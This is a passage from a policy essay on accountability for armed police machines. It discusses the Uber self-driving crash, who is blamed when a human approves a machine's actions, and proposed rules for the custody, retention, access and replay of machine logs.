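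The 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg also partly fits Elish's description. A self-driving Uber test car killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone, so she deserved some of the blame. Still, Uber had chosen to give one person in the car the dull job of watching for rare mistakes.

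Supporters of human authorization should take Elish's argument as a warning. If police name an approver who has four seconds to decide from a blurred picture, they have mostly chosen in advance whom to blame. Approvers should be liable for their own careless decisions, and so should the people who set the deadline, bought the camera and ignored the test results.

### What logs could prove

Supporters of police machines can reply that a machine's stored video and command log would make such injuries much easier to investigate. Detectives in Gatica's case needed thousands of recordings to identify the shooter, and with a log they might have done it in minutes.

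In the Chicago case, Judge Ellis found that videos contradicted agents' accounts of the protests. She also wrote that Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol commander there, had admitted lying about whether a rock hit him before he threw tear gas. In a footnote, she noted that an agent had asked ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report from a brief sentence and some images. An original log would be better evidence than a report like that.

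But police would usually hold the log, and they may have reasons to lose it. American law leaves the injured person to find most of the evidence and gives them no general right to a criminal investigation. Human rights law puts more of the duty on the state. In *Hentschel and Stark v. Germany* (2017), two football fans said that helmeted police in Munich had beaten them and used pepper spray. The European Court of Human Rights couldn't establish that this had happened. In contrast to the Portland ruling on uniforms, it still ruled against Germany, because the officers had worn no individual identification and investigators hadn't properly secured and examined the original video.

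Access and retention rules for armed police machines would need to cover at least the following:

- **Custody:** The machine sends its records straight to an independent body, with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes.
- **Retention:** The body keeps records of any use of force for at least five years, and longer if someone complains or sues. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep logs for only six months, which would have run out before Crespo's arrest. Most American states allow two or three years to bring a civil-rights claim.
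- **Access:** Injured people and their lawyers get the relevant records within 30 days. A judge can restrict publication of trade secrets, but the maker can't use them to withhold evidence.
- **Replay:** The maker preserves the exact software version and settings, so that an independent expert can run the incident again.
- **Missing records:** If the log is missing, the court presumes that it would have supported the injured person, unless the police prove otherwise. Federal courts can now tell a jury to assume this about lost electronic evidence only if somebody destroyed it on purpose.

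Storing aerial video of a march for five years would also preserve a record of who attended. The independent body should therefore keep the video sealed, forbid face searches except to investigate an injury or complaint, and, after a few months, delete footage from flights in which no force was used.

Even a complete log records the operator's decisions better than the maker's. It would show to the millisecond when the operator approved the shot at the woman, but not the meeting a year earlier at which the maker lowered the threshold for flagging a "thrower". Unless the maker also has to keep its test results, warnings and design decisions, the operator will be the easiest person to blame.
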